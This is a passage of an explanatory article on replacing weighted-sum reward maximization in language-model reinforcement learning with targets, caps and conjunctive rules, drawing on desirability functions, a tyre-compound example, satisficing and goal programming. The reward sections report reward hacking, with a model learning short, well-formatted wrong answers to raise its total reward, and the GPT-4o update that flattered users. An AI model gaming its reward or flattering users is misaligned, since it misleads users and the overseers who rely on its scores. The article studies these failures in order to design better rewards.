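# Targets and acceptable ranges instead of maximization when combining reward aspects

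## Reward aspects, weighted sums and over-optimization

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its outputs. A scoring procedure gives each output a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the system so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning in the later stages of building large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. They usually want a response to have several properties, such as being correct, safe and no longer than necessary. Each scored property is called a reward aspect. Developers typically score the aspects separately, multiply each score by a fixed weight, add the results and train the model to make the total as large as possible.

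Process engineers have long given each quality measure a target or an acceptable range instead of maximizing a weighted sum. They combine the results so that excess on one measure cannot make up for failure on another. Whether reward designers should do the same depends on what goes wrong when a model maximizes a weighted sum.

### How the training works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop. The developers give the model a prompt, let it write responses, rate those responses with several reward signals, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

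For matters of taste, the ratings come from a reward model, usually a second language model that outputs a single number. To train it, developers have people compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, then fit the reward model $r$ so that the probability of a person preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))})$. Only the difference between two scores enters this formula, so the scale has no natural zero. For mathematics or code, the ratings can come from a rule-based check, such as comparing the answer with a known one or running the program's tests.

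Most set-ups also charge the model for moving away from where it started. The starting point is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it was before the reward training. The charge is the KL penalty, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as the most popular control of this kind as of 2026. It subtracts from the reward a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

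$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \pi(y)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right],$$

which is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the new model often writes things the old one would hardly ever have written. The policy that maximizes reward minus penalty has a known form: it gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. A response that scores higher by $\beta$ than another therefore gains on it by a factor of about 2.7. The penalty limits how far the model moves in total. It is indifferent to which aspect the movement serves.

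Many of the experiments in later sections use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the others. If the rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, response $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and the update makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Suppose two responses out of eight are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The same goes for a single aspect inside a sum: once every response in the group has the same score on it, it stops influencing the update. A cap (a level above which further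 gains earn nothing) brings about exactly this situation when the whole group has reached it.

### The weighted sum and its exchange rate

With $K$ aspects, scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$ and fixed weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$, the total reward is

$$R=w_1r_1+w_2r_2+\dots+w_Kr_K.$$

Suppose a user asks what dose of a painkiller is safe after drinking. Response A is careful and rather long. Response B gives the right figure in one line but leaves out the warning about liver damage.

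| Aspect | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Brevity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Total reward | | 0.75 | 0.76 |

B wins because its gains in correctness and brevity add 0.22, while its poor safety score subtracts 0.21. Such a rule is called compensatory, because a high score on one aspect can offset a low score on another. Among compensatory rules, the weighted sum is special because it trades aspects off at a constant rate. With these weights, a 0.15 gain in brevity always offsets a 0.1 loss in safety, whether safety falls from 0.9 to 0.8, which might be trivial, or from 0.2 to 0.1.

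Raising the weight on safety would reverse the ranking of this pair, but the higher weight would also apply at the top of the scale, so the model would give up correctness to make an already safe answer slightly safer. A designer cannot use a weight to express a preference like "below 0.5 is unacceptable, above 0.8 I don't care".

The sum also discards information. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that, under equal weights, a correct but badly formatted answer gets the same total as a wrong but well-formatted one, and the training algorithm receives only the total.

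Weights work better when the scores are yes-or-no. With 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, any correct answer beats any wrong one. But a short wrong answer still earns more than a long wrong one, and GRPO can magnify that small difference. If all eight responses to a hard prompt are wrong and only two are short, the short ones earn 0.1 and the others 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the two short responses get an advantage of 1.73, the same as correct answers received in the earlier example. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the reason no fixed weight is safe under GRPO when some prompts are hard.

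### Over-optimization

Over-optimization means pushing a score so far that the true quality designers want, which the score only approximates, stops improving or gets worse. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model earns higher scores even on new prompts, but those higher scores no longer reflect higher quality.

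Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), with models that are small and old by present standards. They wanted to plot true quality against the amount of optimization, but this would have required too many human judgments. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and defined its "gold" score as true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, kept a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies using either reinforcement learning with PPO, a forerunner of GRPO, or best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

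In both cases the proxy score kept going up while the gold score rose, peaked and came down. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with separate constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient above). Roughly, $\alpha$ is the early gain and $\beta$ the damage that builds up. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues had chosen the best-of-n formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and they then tested it at $n=60{,}000$, so it was more than a curve drawn through points already on the page.

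Larger proxies and more comparison data gave higher gold scores and less decline. The gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy, so the larger policy did not over-optimize sooner. A KL penalty made training settle closer to the initial policy, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, so it may not hold for KL penalties in general. It leaves room for a method that raises the gold score at a given distance.

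Random error in the proxy score isn't enough to explain why the curve turns down. If the proxy equals true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed, then each extra point of proxy score brings on average $\text{Var}(X)/(\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z))$ points of quality. With equal variances, that is half a point, so expected quality keeps rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the proxy being wrong outside the range of its training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better among those that raters saw, the reward model scores longer answers higher without limit, and the policy produces answers beyond the length at which longer is better.

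The two explanations have opposite implications for caps. Capping a score that is merely noisy discards real improvement, but if the score fails beyond some range, a cap near the edge of that range removes the reward for going further.

Later work has mostly confirmed this picture. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by about 2.3 units. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of the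 same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model, in best-of-n selection, and in set-ups that keep retraining the reward model on fresh feedback.

A flawed score does not always lead to this decline, so Wang and colleagues go too far when they call it a "structural guarantee" for any such score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simple counterexample of a score that is too high by the same constant for every response. That score is inaccurate, but it ranks responses perfectly, so optimizing it does no harm. The noise calculation supports the same conclusion. Whether optimization does harm depends on whether the errors favour the kind of response it makes more common, which has to be checked for each aspect.

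### Two faults that look alike

A weighted sum can fail even when each score in it keeps tracking quality as the model is optimized. Correctness is hard to achieve and brevity is easy, so a model rewarded separately for each can gain reward through brevity while neglecting correctness. In one mathematics run by Yuan and colleagues, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 within five training steps while accuracy dropped from 0.258 to 0.090. The checks on accuracy, format and length were all valid, but the model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn nearly 2 points out of 3.

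With both faults, the reward rises while the model gets worse, but the separate aspect scores distinguish them. If an easy aspect has crowded out a hard one, the hard aspect's score falls even though the total rises. A score that has stopped tracking quality stays high, so only an outside measure reveals the problem.

The two faults also need different remedies. Li and colleagues produced crowding out with a brevity reward that gave 1 to any response under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and 0 otherwise. This reward was already capped, so the model gained nothing by going further below 200 tokens, but it still collapsed into bare guesses. Bounding a score is therefore a remedy for the first fault but may not prevent crowding out. Conversely, rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct doesn't help if the correctness check is easy to fool.

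A real failure can involve both a flawed score and a flawed combination of scores. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and withdrew it within days. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI judged that this signal can favour agreeable answers, which is a flaw in the score. It also believed that the update's changes together had weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting flattery, which is a flaw in the combination. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment showing how much each flaw contributed.

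### What a designer can change

As an alternative to a weighted sum of raw scores, a designer can change the curve that converts each measurement into a score. The curve can rise without limit, level off at a cap, peak at a target and fall on both sides, or stay flat across an acceptable range. Engineers' desirability functions are curves like these, scaled from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (fully satisfactory). Changing the curve mainly affects the first fault.

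The rule for combining the scores mainly affects the second. A conjunctive rule, such as the minimum or the product, gives reward only to the extent that all aspects are satisfied. Gating credits the other aspects only once a priority aspect is satisfied. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, gives the formula $R=R_{\text{goal}}+g(R_{\text{goal}})\cdot(R_{\text{aux1}}+R_{\text{aux2}}+\dots)$, where $g$ is near zero for a wrong answer.

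Someone has to choose the targets or ranges. A length target in tokens is easy to state and check. A target for a reward model's score is harder to set, because the scale has no fixed zero and the point at which a higher score no longer means higher quality depends on the reward model's size and the amount of data used to train it. A target that suits one reward model may be wrong for its replacement.

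## How desirability functions combine several measurements

For each quality measure of a product, an engineer draws a curve, called a desirability function, that converts the measurement to a score from 0 to 1. The engineer then combines the scores into one number and looks for the production settings that maximize this number. The method still uses maximization, but the curves set the targets and acceptable ranges and limit how much any one measure can contribute.

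Edwin Harrington Jr. introduced and named the desirability function in the journal *Industrial Quality Control* in 1965. *Simultaneous Optimization of Several Response Variables* (Derringer and Suich, 1980) replaced his curves with more adjustable ones, which many statistics packages still use. *A Practical Guide to Optimizing Industrial Thermal Spraying through Comparative Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) describes the approach as mathematically unsophisticated but still among the most widely used in industry. Users of desirability functions have to fix the limits and weights before the search starts.

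### Harrington's curve

Take a measure $Y$ that should stay between a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$. Harrington rescaled it so that the limits fall at −1 and +1, and then applied an exponential:

$$Y'=\frac{2Y-(U+L)}{U-L},\qquad d=e^{-|Y'|^{n}}.$$

The score is 1 at the midpoint and $1/e$, about 0.37, at either limit. The exponent $n$ controls how flat the top of the curve is. Halfway between the midpoint and a limit, the score is 0.61 with $n=1$ and 0.94 with $n=4$, so with a large $n$ the function approximates an acceptable range. For a measure that should simply be high, Harrington used an S-shaped curve. *Distribution of Desirability Index in Multicriteria Optimization using Desirability Functions* (Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem, 2005) gives its formula as $d=e^{-e^{-a-bY}}$.

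Harrington also described what the scores meant. According to Steuer (1999), in *Multi-Criteria-Optimisation and Desirability Indices*, a score of 1 meant "improvement beyond this point has no value", 0.63 to 0.8 was good, 0.3 to 0.4 was borderline and anything lower was unacceptable. The scale was therefore capped from the beginning. Steuer objects that the target curve is always symmetric, although being too hard and being too soft, for example, are rarely equally bad.

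### The Derringer–Suich formulas

Derringer and Suich built their curves from straight or bent ramps. If larger is better, the engineer chooses a floor $L$, a value $T$ that is high enough, and an exponent $s$:

$$d=\begin{cases}0 & Y<L\\[2pt] \left(\dfrac{Y-L}{T-L}\right)^{s} & L\le Y\le T\\[2pt] 1 & Y>T.\end{cases}$$

With $L=0.5$ and $T=0.8$, this curve expresses the preference about safety that no weight could express in the painkiller example.

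If smaller is better, the ramp runs the other way, from 1 at a low enough value $T$ to 0 at a ceiling $U$:

$$d=\begin{cases}1 & Y<T\\[2pt] \left(\dfrac{U-Y}{U-T}\right)^{s} & T\le Y\le U\\[2pt] 0 & Y>U.\end{cases}$$

For a measure with a target, the two ramps meet at a peak, and each side has its own exponent:

$$d=\begin{cases}\left(\dfrac{Y-L}{T-L}\right)^{s} & L\le Y\le T\\[4pt] \left(\dfrac{U-Y}{U-T}\right)^{t} & T\le Y\le U\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

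The ramp is straight when the exponent $s$ is 1. An exponent below 1 makes it concave, so most of the score comes early. With $s=0.2$, a measurement halfway along the ramp scores 0.87. An exponent above 1 makes the ramp convex, and with $s=5$ the same measurement scores 0.03. (NIST's *Multiple responses*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, swaps the terms "convex" and "concave".) *The desirability Package* (Kuhn, 2016) explains that exponents below 1 make a criterion easier to satisfy and exponents above 1 make it harder.

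An acceptable range needs no ramp. In Stat-Ease's *Desirability Details*, the "in range" goal scores 1 anywhere between the limits and 0 outside them.

### The geometric mean

Harrington, and later Derringer and Suich, combined the scores with the geometric mean. For $K$ measures the composite desirability is

$$D=(d_1d_2\cdots d_K)^{1/K},$$

or, with weights that add up to 1,

$$D=d_1^{w_1}d_2^{w_2}\cdots d_K^{w_K}.$$

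If any score is zero, $D$ is zero. Otherwise $\ln D=\sum_i w_i\ln d_i$, so maximizing the geometric mean is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of logarithms. The gain in one score needed to offset a small loss in another therefore depends on the current values of both. Before weighting, a fall in safety from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers its logarithm by 0.12, a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.69, and the reduction grows without limit as safety approaches zero.

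In the painkiller example, the weighted geometric mean reverses the ranking. With the same scores and weights as before, the careful response gets 0.72 and the one without the warning gets 0.62. If the safety score first goes through the curve with a floor of 0.5, the response without the warning gets zero.

The upper bound of 1 also matters when scores are multiplied because, as Steuer points out, a score above 1 could make up for shortcomings elsewhere. Suppose one item scores 4 and 0.1 on two measures and another scores 0.6 on both. Their geometric means are 0.63 and 0.60, so the first item ranks higher despite its 0.1. Capping the 4 at 1 lowers the first item's mean to 0.32, which puts it below the second.

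The method has two types of parameter, exponents and weights, and their names are confusing. In Minitab's *What are individual desirability and composite desirability?*, "weight" is the setting from 0.1 to 10 that shapes the curve, while "importance" is the exponent in the geometric mean. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) counts having both types as a drawback of an otherwise intuitive method. For one-sided ramps the two are interchangeable, because $(u^{s})^{w}=u^{sw}$, where $u$ is the position on the ramp from 0 to 1, $s$ is the curve's exponent and $w$ is the measure's importance. Doubling one measure's exponent therefore ranks the options exactly as doubling its importance would. Only a target curve needs separate exponents for its two sides, since an engineer may mind overshooting more than undershooting.

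Stat-Ease multiplies the score for an "in range" goal into the product but leaves the goal out of the count $K$. Otherwise, adding a satisfied range to two measures that score 0.5 each would raise $D$ from 0.50 to 0.63, even though the product would not change.

Desirability scores can also be combined with the arithmetic mean or the minimum, which Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem list as the other common choices besides the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean is just a weighted sum of bounded scores.

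### Twenty tyre compounds

Derringer and Suich illustrated their method with rubber for tyre treads. They varied the amounts of silica, which strengthens the rubber; silane, which binds the silica to the rubber; and sulfur, which links the rubber's molecules together under heat. They made 20 test batches and measured four properties of each.

| Property | What it indicates | Acceptable | Full score |
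|---|---|---|---|
| Abrasion index | Resistance to wear | above 120 | 170 or more |
| Modulus | Stiffness when stretched | above 1,000 | 1,300 or more |
| Elongation at break (%) | Stretch before snapping | 400 to 600 | 500 |
| Hardness | Resistance to denting | 60 to 75 | 67.5 |

NIST gives the measurements and the acceptable ranges. The upper targets of 170 and 1,300 come from two software manuals that rework the example, TIBCO's *Special Topics Example 1* and SigmaXL's *Historical DOE Analyze*. SigmaXL explains the target of 170 as a practical judgment that a higher abrasion index is no more desirable than an index of 170. All the desirability ramps are straight lines.

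These data allow a comparison of three ways to choose the best batch. The simplest adds up the measurements, after dividing each by the width of its ramp to put them on a common scale:

$$S=\frac{Y_1-120}{50}+\frac{Y_2-1000}{300}-\frac{|Y_3-500|}{100}-\frac{|Y_4-67.5|}{7.5},$$

where $Y_1$ to $Y_4$ are abrasion, modulus, elongation and hardness. The second rule adds the four desirabilities, each between 0 and 1. The third takes their geometric mean. The table shows five of the batches, with measurements outside the acceptable range in bold.

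| Run | Abrasion | Modulus | Elongation | Hardness | Unbounded sum | Sum of desirabilities | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 198 | 2,294 | **240** | 74.5 | 2.34 | 2.07 | 0 |
| 10 | 154 | 1,690 | **260** | 70.0 | 0.25 | 2.35 | 0 |
| 13 | **116** | 2,184 | 520 | 65.0 | 3.33 | 2.47 | 0 |
| 17 | 140 | 1,145 | 430 | 68.0 | 0.12 | 2.12 | 0.48 |
| 18 | 142 | 1,090 | 430 | 68.0 | −0.03 | 1.97 | 0.44 |

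The unbounded sum is highest for run 13, which wears out too fast to be acceptable. Its modulus, far higher than anyone needs, adds 3.95 points, while its shortfall in abrasion subtracts only 0.08.

Bounding the scores cuts the modulus contribution to 1, but run 13 still ranks first. Its abrasion score is now zero, the worst possible. That is only 0.40 below run 17's, and run 13 more than makes up the difference with modulus and elongation. Run 17 ranks seventh, behind six batches that each fail a limit.

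Run 17 has the highest geometric mean. Only runs 17 and 18 are within all four ranges, so only they score above zero. Using the minimum instead would also leave only these two above zero, but they would tie, because the lowest score of each is 0.30.

Bounded curves and a conjunctive rule are therefore separate choices, and in this comparison the rule made the difference. Run 17 would still rank first if the caps on abrasion and modulus were removed but the floors and the geometric mean were kept. Bartz-Beielstein (2025), in *Multi-Objective Optimization and Hyperparameter Tuning With Desirability Functions*, calls desirability functions a better choice than a weighted sum, and suspects that people use the sum only because they don't know its disadvantages. The tyre data support that preference only when the desirability functions are combined by a rule that gives an overall score of zero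 if any single desirability is zero. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* likewise says that the method avoids extreme solutions partly because of the particular curves and the geometric mean used in its tests.

A weighted sum of the four desirabilities ranks run 17 first if the weights are 1, 0.25, 0.8 and 2, but these weights were chosen with the knowledge that run 17 should rank first. They also put run 1 third, even though it fails on both abrasion and modulus. Another set of batches might need different weights, whereas the limits describe what a tyre needs and apply to any batch.

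### From the best batch to the best recipe

Runs 15 to 20 used the same recipe, but their elongation ranged from 380 to 430, and four of the six fell below the floor of 400. Run 17's result was partly luck. For this reason, engineers normally fit a separate formula to predict each property from the ingredient levels, then search for the recipe with the highest predicted $D$ rather than just picking the best measured run.

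Derringer and Suich used quadratic formulas and found an optimum of $D=0.583$. At that optimum, silica and silane are near the middle of the tested range, and there is less sulfur than in runs 15 to 20. SigmaXL reproduces the result and gives the details.

| Property | Prediction | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Abrasion index | 129.4 | 0.19 |
| Modulus | 1,300.0 | 1.00 |
| Elongation at break | 465.9 | 0.66 |
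| Hardness | 68.0 | 0.93 |

NIST reports a slightly different optimum, with $D=0.596$. Its table reverses the sign of the sulfur level in four runs. The data yield the sulfur coefficients that Steuer gives from the original article only if those signs are switched back. The measured properties are the same, so the comparison of the three rules still holds.

The predicted modulus is exactly at its cap of 1,300. Up to that point, the benefit of a higher modulus outweighed the losses in other properties. Beyond it, a higher modulus added nothing to the desirability score, so the search stopped there. Without the cap, the search would have continued to trade other properties for modulus. The caps did not affect the choice among the 20 batches, but they did affect the best recipe.

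A composite desirability depends on how users set the limits, so a value of 0.58 doesn't mean that the tyre is 58% good. Lowering the abrasion target from 170 to 140, for example, would raise run 17's score from 0.48 to 0.61 without changing the rubber. Stat-Ease's *Desirability Function* therefore advises users not to chase a high value. Harrington's verbal scale can't be used to interpret Derringer and Suich's scores either, because a measurement at its limit scores 0.37 on his curve and 0 on theirs.

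### How hard each aspect pulls

A search that improves $D$ step by step puts most effort where a small gain raises $D$ most. Differentiating $\ln D=\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \ln d_i$ with respect to one score gives

$$\frac{1}{D}\frac{\partial D}{\partial d_i}=\frac{1}{Kd_i},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial d_i}=\frac{D}{Kd_i}.$$

The derivative of the geometric mean $D$ with respect to each aspect's score is inversely proportional to that score. With two aspects at 0.9 and 0.3, $D$ is 0.52 and the derivatives are 0.29 and 0.87, so a small improvement in the weaker aspect raises $D$ three times as much as the same improvement in the stronger one. For the arithmetic mean, both derivatives are 0.5. For the minimum, the derivative is 1 for the weaker aspect and 0 for the stronger one.

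The geometric mean lets a high score compensate for a low one as long as no score is zero. It ranks scores of 0.9 and 0.3 (0.52) above 0.5 and 0.5 (0.50), whereas the minimum gives the balanced pair the higher rank. But the lower the weaker score, the larger the gain on the stronger one needed to offset a further loss. At 0.9 and 0.3, offsetting a loss of 0.01 on the weaker aspect requires a gain of 0.03 on the stronger one. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) notes that economists use the same product form, known as the Cobb–Douglas utility function. With equal weights, a rise of roughly 1% in one score offsets a 1% fall in another.

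For a measurement on a rising ramp, multiplying by the slope of the curve gives

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial Y_i}=\frac{D}{K}\cdot\frac{s}{Y_i-L_i}.$$

What counts is the distance above the floor. A measurement barely above its floor dominates the search.

A strong incentive to improve a low-scoring aspect does not guarantee a balanced result, because the aspects may conflict. At the optimal tyre recipe, a small increase in abrasion desirability would raise the overall score about 3.5 times as much as an equal increase in elongation desirability. Abrasion desirability is still 0.19, because any recipe change that improves it would lower the overall score at least as much by worsening other properties.

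### Flat zones and dead zones

Above a cap the desirability curve is flat, so the search can raise the overall score only by improving the other aspects. Kuhn gives the example of a chemical reaction in which conversion, the share of raw material that reacts, should be high ($L=80$, $T=97$) and thermal activity should be near 57.5, within limits of 55 and 60. In a box-shaped region of permitted settings, the best predicted result is a conversion of 95.1 and an activity of 57.5, with $D=0.94$. In a spherical region of radius 2, which extends slightly beyond the tested settings, the search reaches $D=1$. Both aspects are then fully satisfied, and a conversion of 99 would score no higher than one of 97.

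The flat zone removes the incentive to go further but does not penalize doing so. Run 4 gets full marks for a modulus of 2,294, just as it would for 1,300. If excess stiffness did damage that the other measures missed, the score would not reflect it. An engineer who suspects such damage needs a target or a range, which adds an upper limit.

The problem is more serious when a measurement is below its floor. One score of zero makes $D$ zero whatever the other scores are, and $D$ stays at zero until every failing measurement crosses its floor. Run 13, which misses one limit by four points of abrasion, therefore gets the same $D$ as run 5, which misses three limits. Of the 20 batches, 18 have a $D$ of zero. A language model trained on such a score with GRPO would have the same difficulty with any prompt where every response in the group fails on some aspect.

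Composite desirability drops sharply to zero when one measurement falls outside its acceptable range. For the recipe of runs 15 to 20, Derringer and Suich's formulas predict an elongation of 400.4, only 0.4 above the floor. TIBCO calculates a composite desirability of 0.18 for this recipe. If the predicted elongation were half a point lower, the composite would be zero.

Zero regions can also split the workable settings into separate regions. Steuer shows this with one ingredient and one property, where desirability has two peaks and falls to zero between them. A search that moves only toward higher desirability finds the nearer peak, or neither if it starts where desirability is zero. Steuer warns that users had applied such searches without checking for this problem. Kuhn restarts the search from many points and uses a method that doesn't need derivatives, and TIBCO's software can also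 test every point on a grid.

Another remedy is to change the curves. In 1996 del Castillo, Montgomery and McCarville rounded off the corners of the Derringer–Suich curves with fourth-degree polynomials, so that the curves have a defined slope everywhere. This doesn't remove the dead zone, since a slope of zero still gives the search no direction. JMP's *Construction of Desirability Functions* (2026), from the manual of another statistics package, describes smooth curves with exponential tails that remove it. JMP does not let users set the points that define these curves at exactly 0 or 1. An abrasion index of 110 then scores slightly better than one of 100, although both are poor, so the search can leave the dead zone. Harrington's exponential curves already had this property. The drawback is that an unacceptable product no longer scores exactly zero.

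A cruder fix is to replace zeros with a small number. Kuhn's 2016 package has a setting for this, meant for problems with so many measures that hardly any option satisfies them all. *Desirability Functions for Multiparameter Optimization* (Kuhn, 2025) documents the package's successor, which includes the setting for users who want the geometric mean without excluding options completely. In the tyre data, a value of 0.01 works well. Run 13 rises from 0 to 0.27, still far below run 17's 0.48, and the failing batches can now be ranked. With a value of 0.11, however, run 13 scores 0.49 and returns to first place, because a minimum that high makes the rule compensatory again.

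Such a minimum also gives the search less guidance than a smooth tail. With a constant 0.01 below the floor, improving modulus, elongation and hardness can raise $D$, but raising abrasion from 100 to 119 still has no effect. The search may therefore improve the properties that were already acceptable and leave the failing one unchanged.

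## Satisficing and goal programming

An engineer who uses desirability functions still searches for the highest composite score. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon described a decision-maker who instead sets a minimum acceptable level, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it, without searching further. Simon called this satisficing, a blend of "satisfying" and "sufficing", in a 1956 follow-up paper about how a simple organism could find enough food.

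### Stopping at good enough

Economists of the time assumed that people know all their options, can rate every outcome on a single scale and work out which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations in complicated situations. He replaced the scale with two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. For example, a person selling a house might regard any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory.

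When options are judged on several aspects, each aspect has its own threshold, which Simon called an aspiration level, and an option is satisfactory only if it reaches all of them. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige therefore doesn't have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. The rule is conjunctive, so no salary makes up for an unacceptable climate.

The search can be much shorter as a result. Simon tried this on two chess positions, where looking sixteen moves ahead gives about $10^{24}$ possible lines of play. He had to examine fewer than 100 of them because he looked only for a clearly winning position.

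Thresholds also change with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. A long, unsuccessful search therefore eventually makes some option acceptable. A more persistent searcher looks for new options before lowering the threshold.

The seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon pointed out that the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. In that case, a threshold can even be the best strategy. A seller who knows the probabilities of future offers should accept any offer above the average price the house would fetch if it stayed unsold that day.

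Suppose a seller receives one offer a day for three days, every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and the seller must take whatever comes on the third day. The third offer averages $15,000, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above that. This rule brings in $16,250 on average from the second day onward, so on the first day the seller should accept anything above $16,250. Using both thresholds averages $16,953. A seller who holds out for $15,000 on the first two days averages $16,875, only $78 less. Holding out for $12,000 averages $15,960.

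Suppose the seller does the same calculation but wrongly expects offers between $15,000 and $25,000. The thresholds are then $21,250 and $20,000. No buyer offers more than $20,000, so the seller ends up with the third offer, worth $15,000 on average. Even the crude $12,000 threshold does better. But a fixed threshold of $20,000, based on the same mistaken forecast, would do just as badly. Simon expected sellers without reliable odds to start with a high threshold and adjust it as offers came in.

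### Known and unknown odds

In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) review more than 60 years of research and find a similar division. When decision-makers know all the options, outcomes and probabilities, satisficing tends to perform worse than optimization, except in searches where the best strategy is itself a threshold. When nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, satisficing can match or beat more complex methods.

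One of their examples is a rule that marketing managers use: a customer who has bought nothing for a set number of days will not come back. Across 60 datasets, rules of this kind predicted future events better than logistic regression and random forests, which used far more information. Artinger and colleagues explain such results by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts,

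$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{irreducible noise}.$$

Bias is the systematic error of a method that is too simple or otherwise wrong. Variance is the error from fitting the method to one limited sample rather than another. A rule with a single threshold has little to fit, so its variance is low, which can outweigh its greater bias.

The advantage depends on scarce data. In tests on 63 datasets, it disappeared as the samples grew. Artinger and colleagues conclude that no class of strategies is generally superior when the odds are unknown. Much of the favourable evidence comes from Gigerenzer and his collaborators, who developed many of the simple rules.

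A flawed reward resembles the case of unknown odds. The training algorithm can compute the reward of any response exactly, but the designers don't know how reward relates to true quality for responses unlike those used to train the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that more comparison data reduced over-optimization, which also fits this analogy. An exact rule-based check is closer to the case of known odds, so a threshold is less useful there.

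This is only an analogy. The rules in the review mostly predict something from a few clues, which is different from pursuing a flawed score up to a threshold. The bias–variance explanation also assumes new cases resemble old ones, whereas training changes the responses the reward model scores.

Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, give a poorly defined objective as one reason to satisfice. They study repeated choices among options with unknown average payouts, like a row of slot machines. If option $i$ pays $m_i$ on average and the threshold is $M$, choosing it costs

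$$\max(M-m_i,\,0),$$

so every option above the threshold is equally good. Reverdy and colleagues prove that satisficing problems of this kind are equivalent to standard maximizing ones, which lets them reuse known performance limits. But their mathematics treats the payout as what the player really wants. It covers random variation in the payout and leaves out the possibility that the payout measures the wrong thing.

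### Shortfalls and excesses

Simon pointed out that planners already had a tool for satisficing. In linear programming, a plan must stay within limits on labour, materials and so on, written as linear inequalities. A required profit is one more inequality, and any plan that satisfies them all is acceptable, though sometimes no such plan exists.

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed goal programming for that situation. According to González-Pachón and Romero (2010), in *Goal Programming*, the idea first appeared in a 1955 paper on executive pay at General Electric, and the name followed in Charnes and Cooper's 1961 book. For each aspect $i$, the planner chooses a target $t_i$ and writes

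$$f_i(x)+n_i-p_i=t_i,$$

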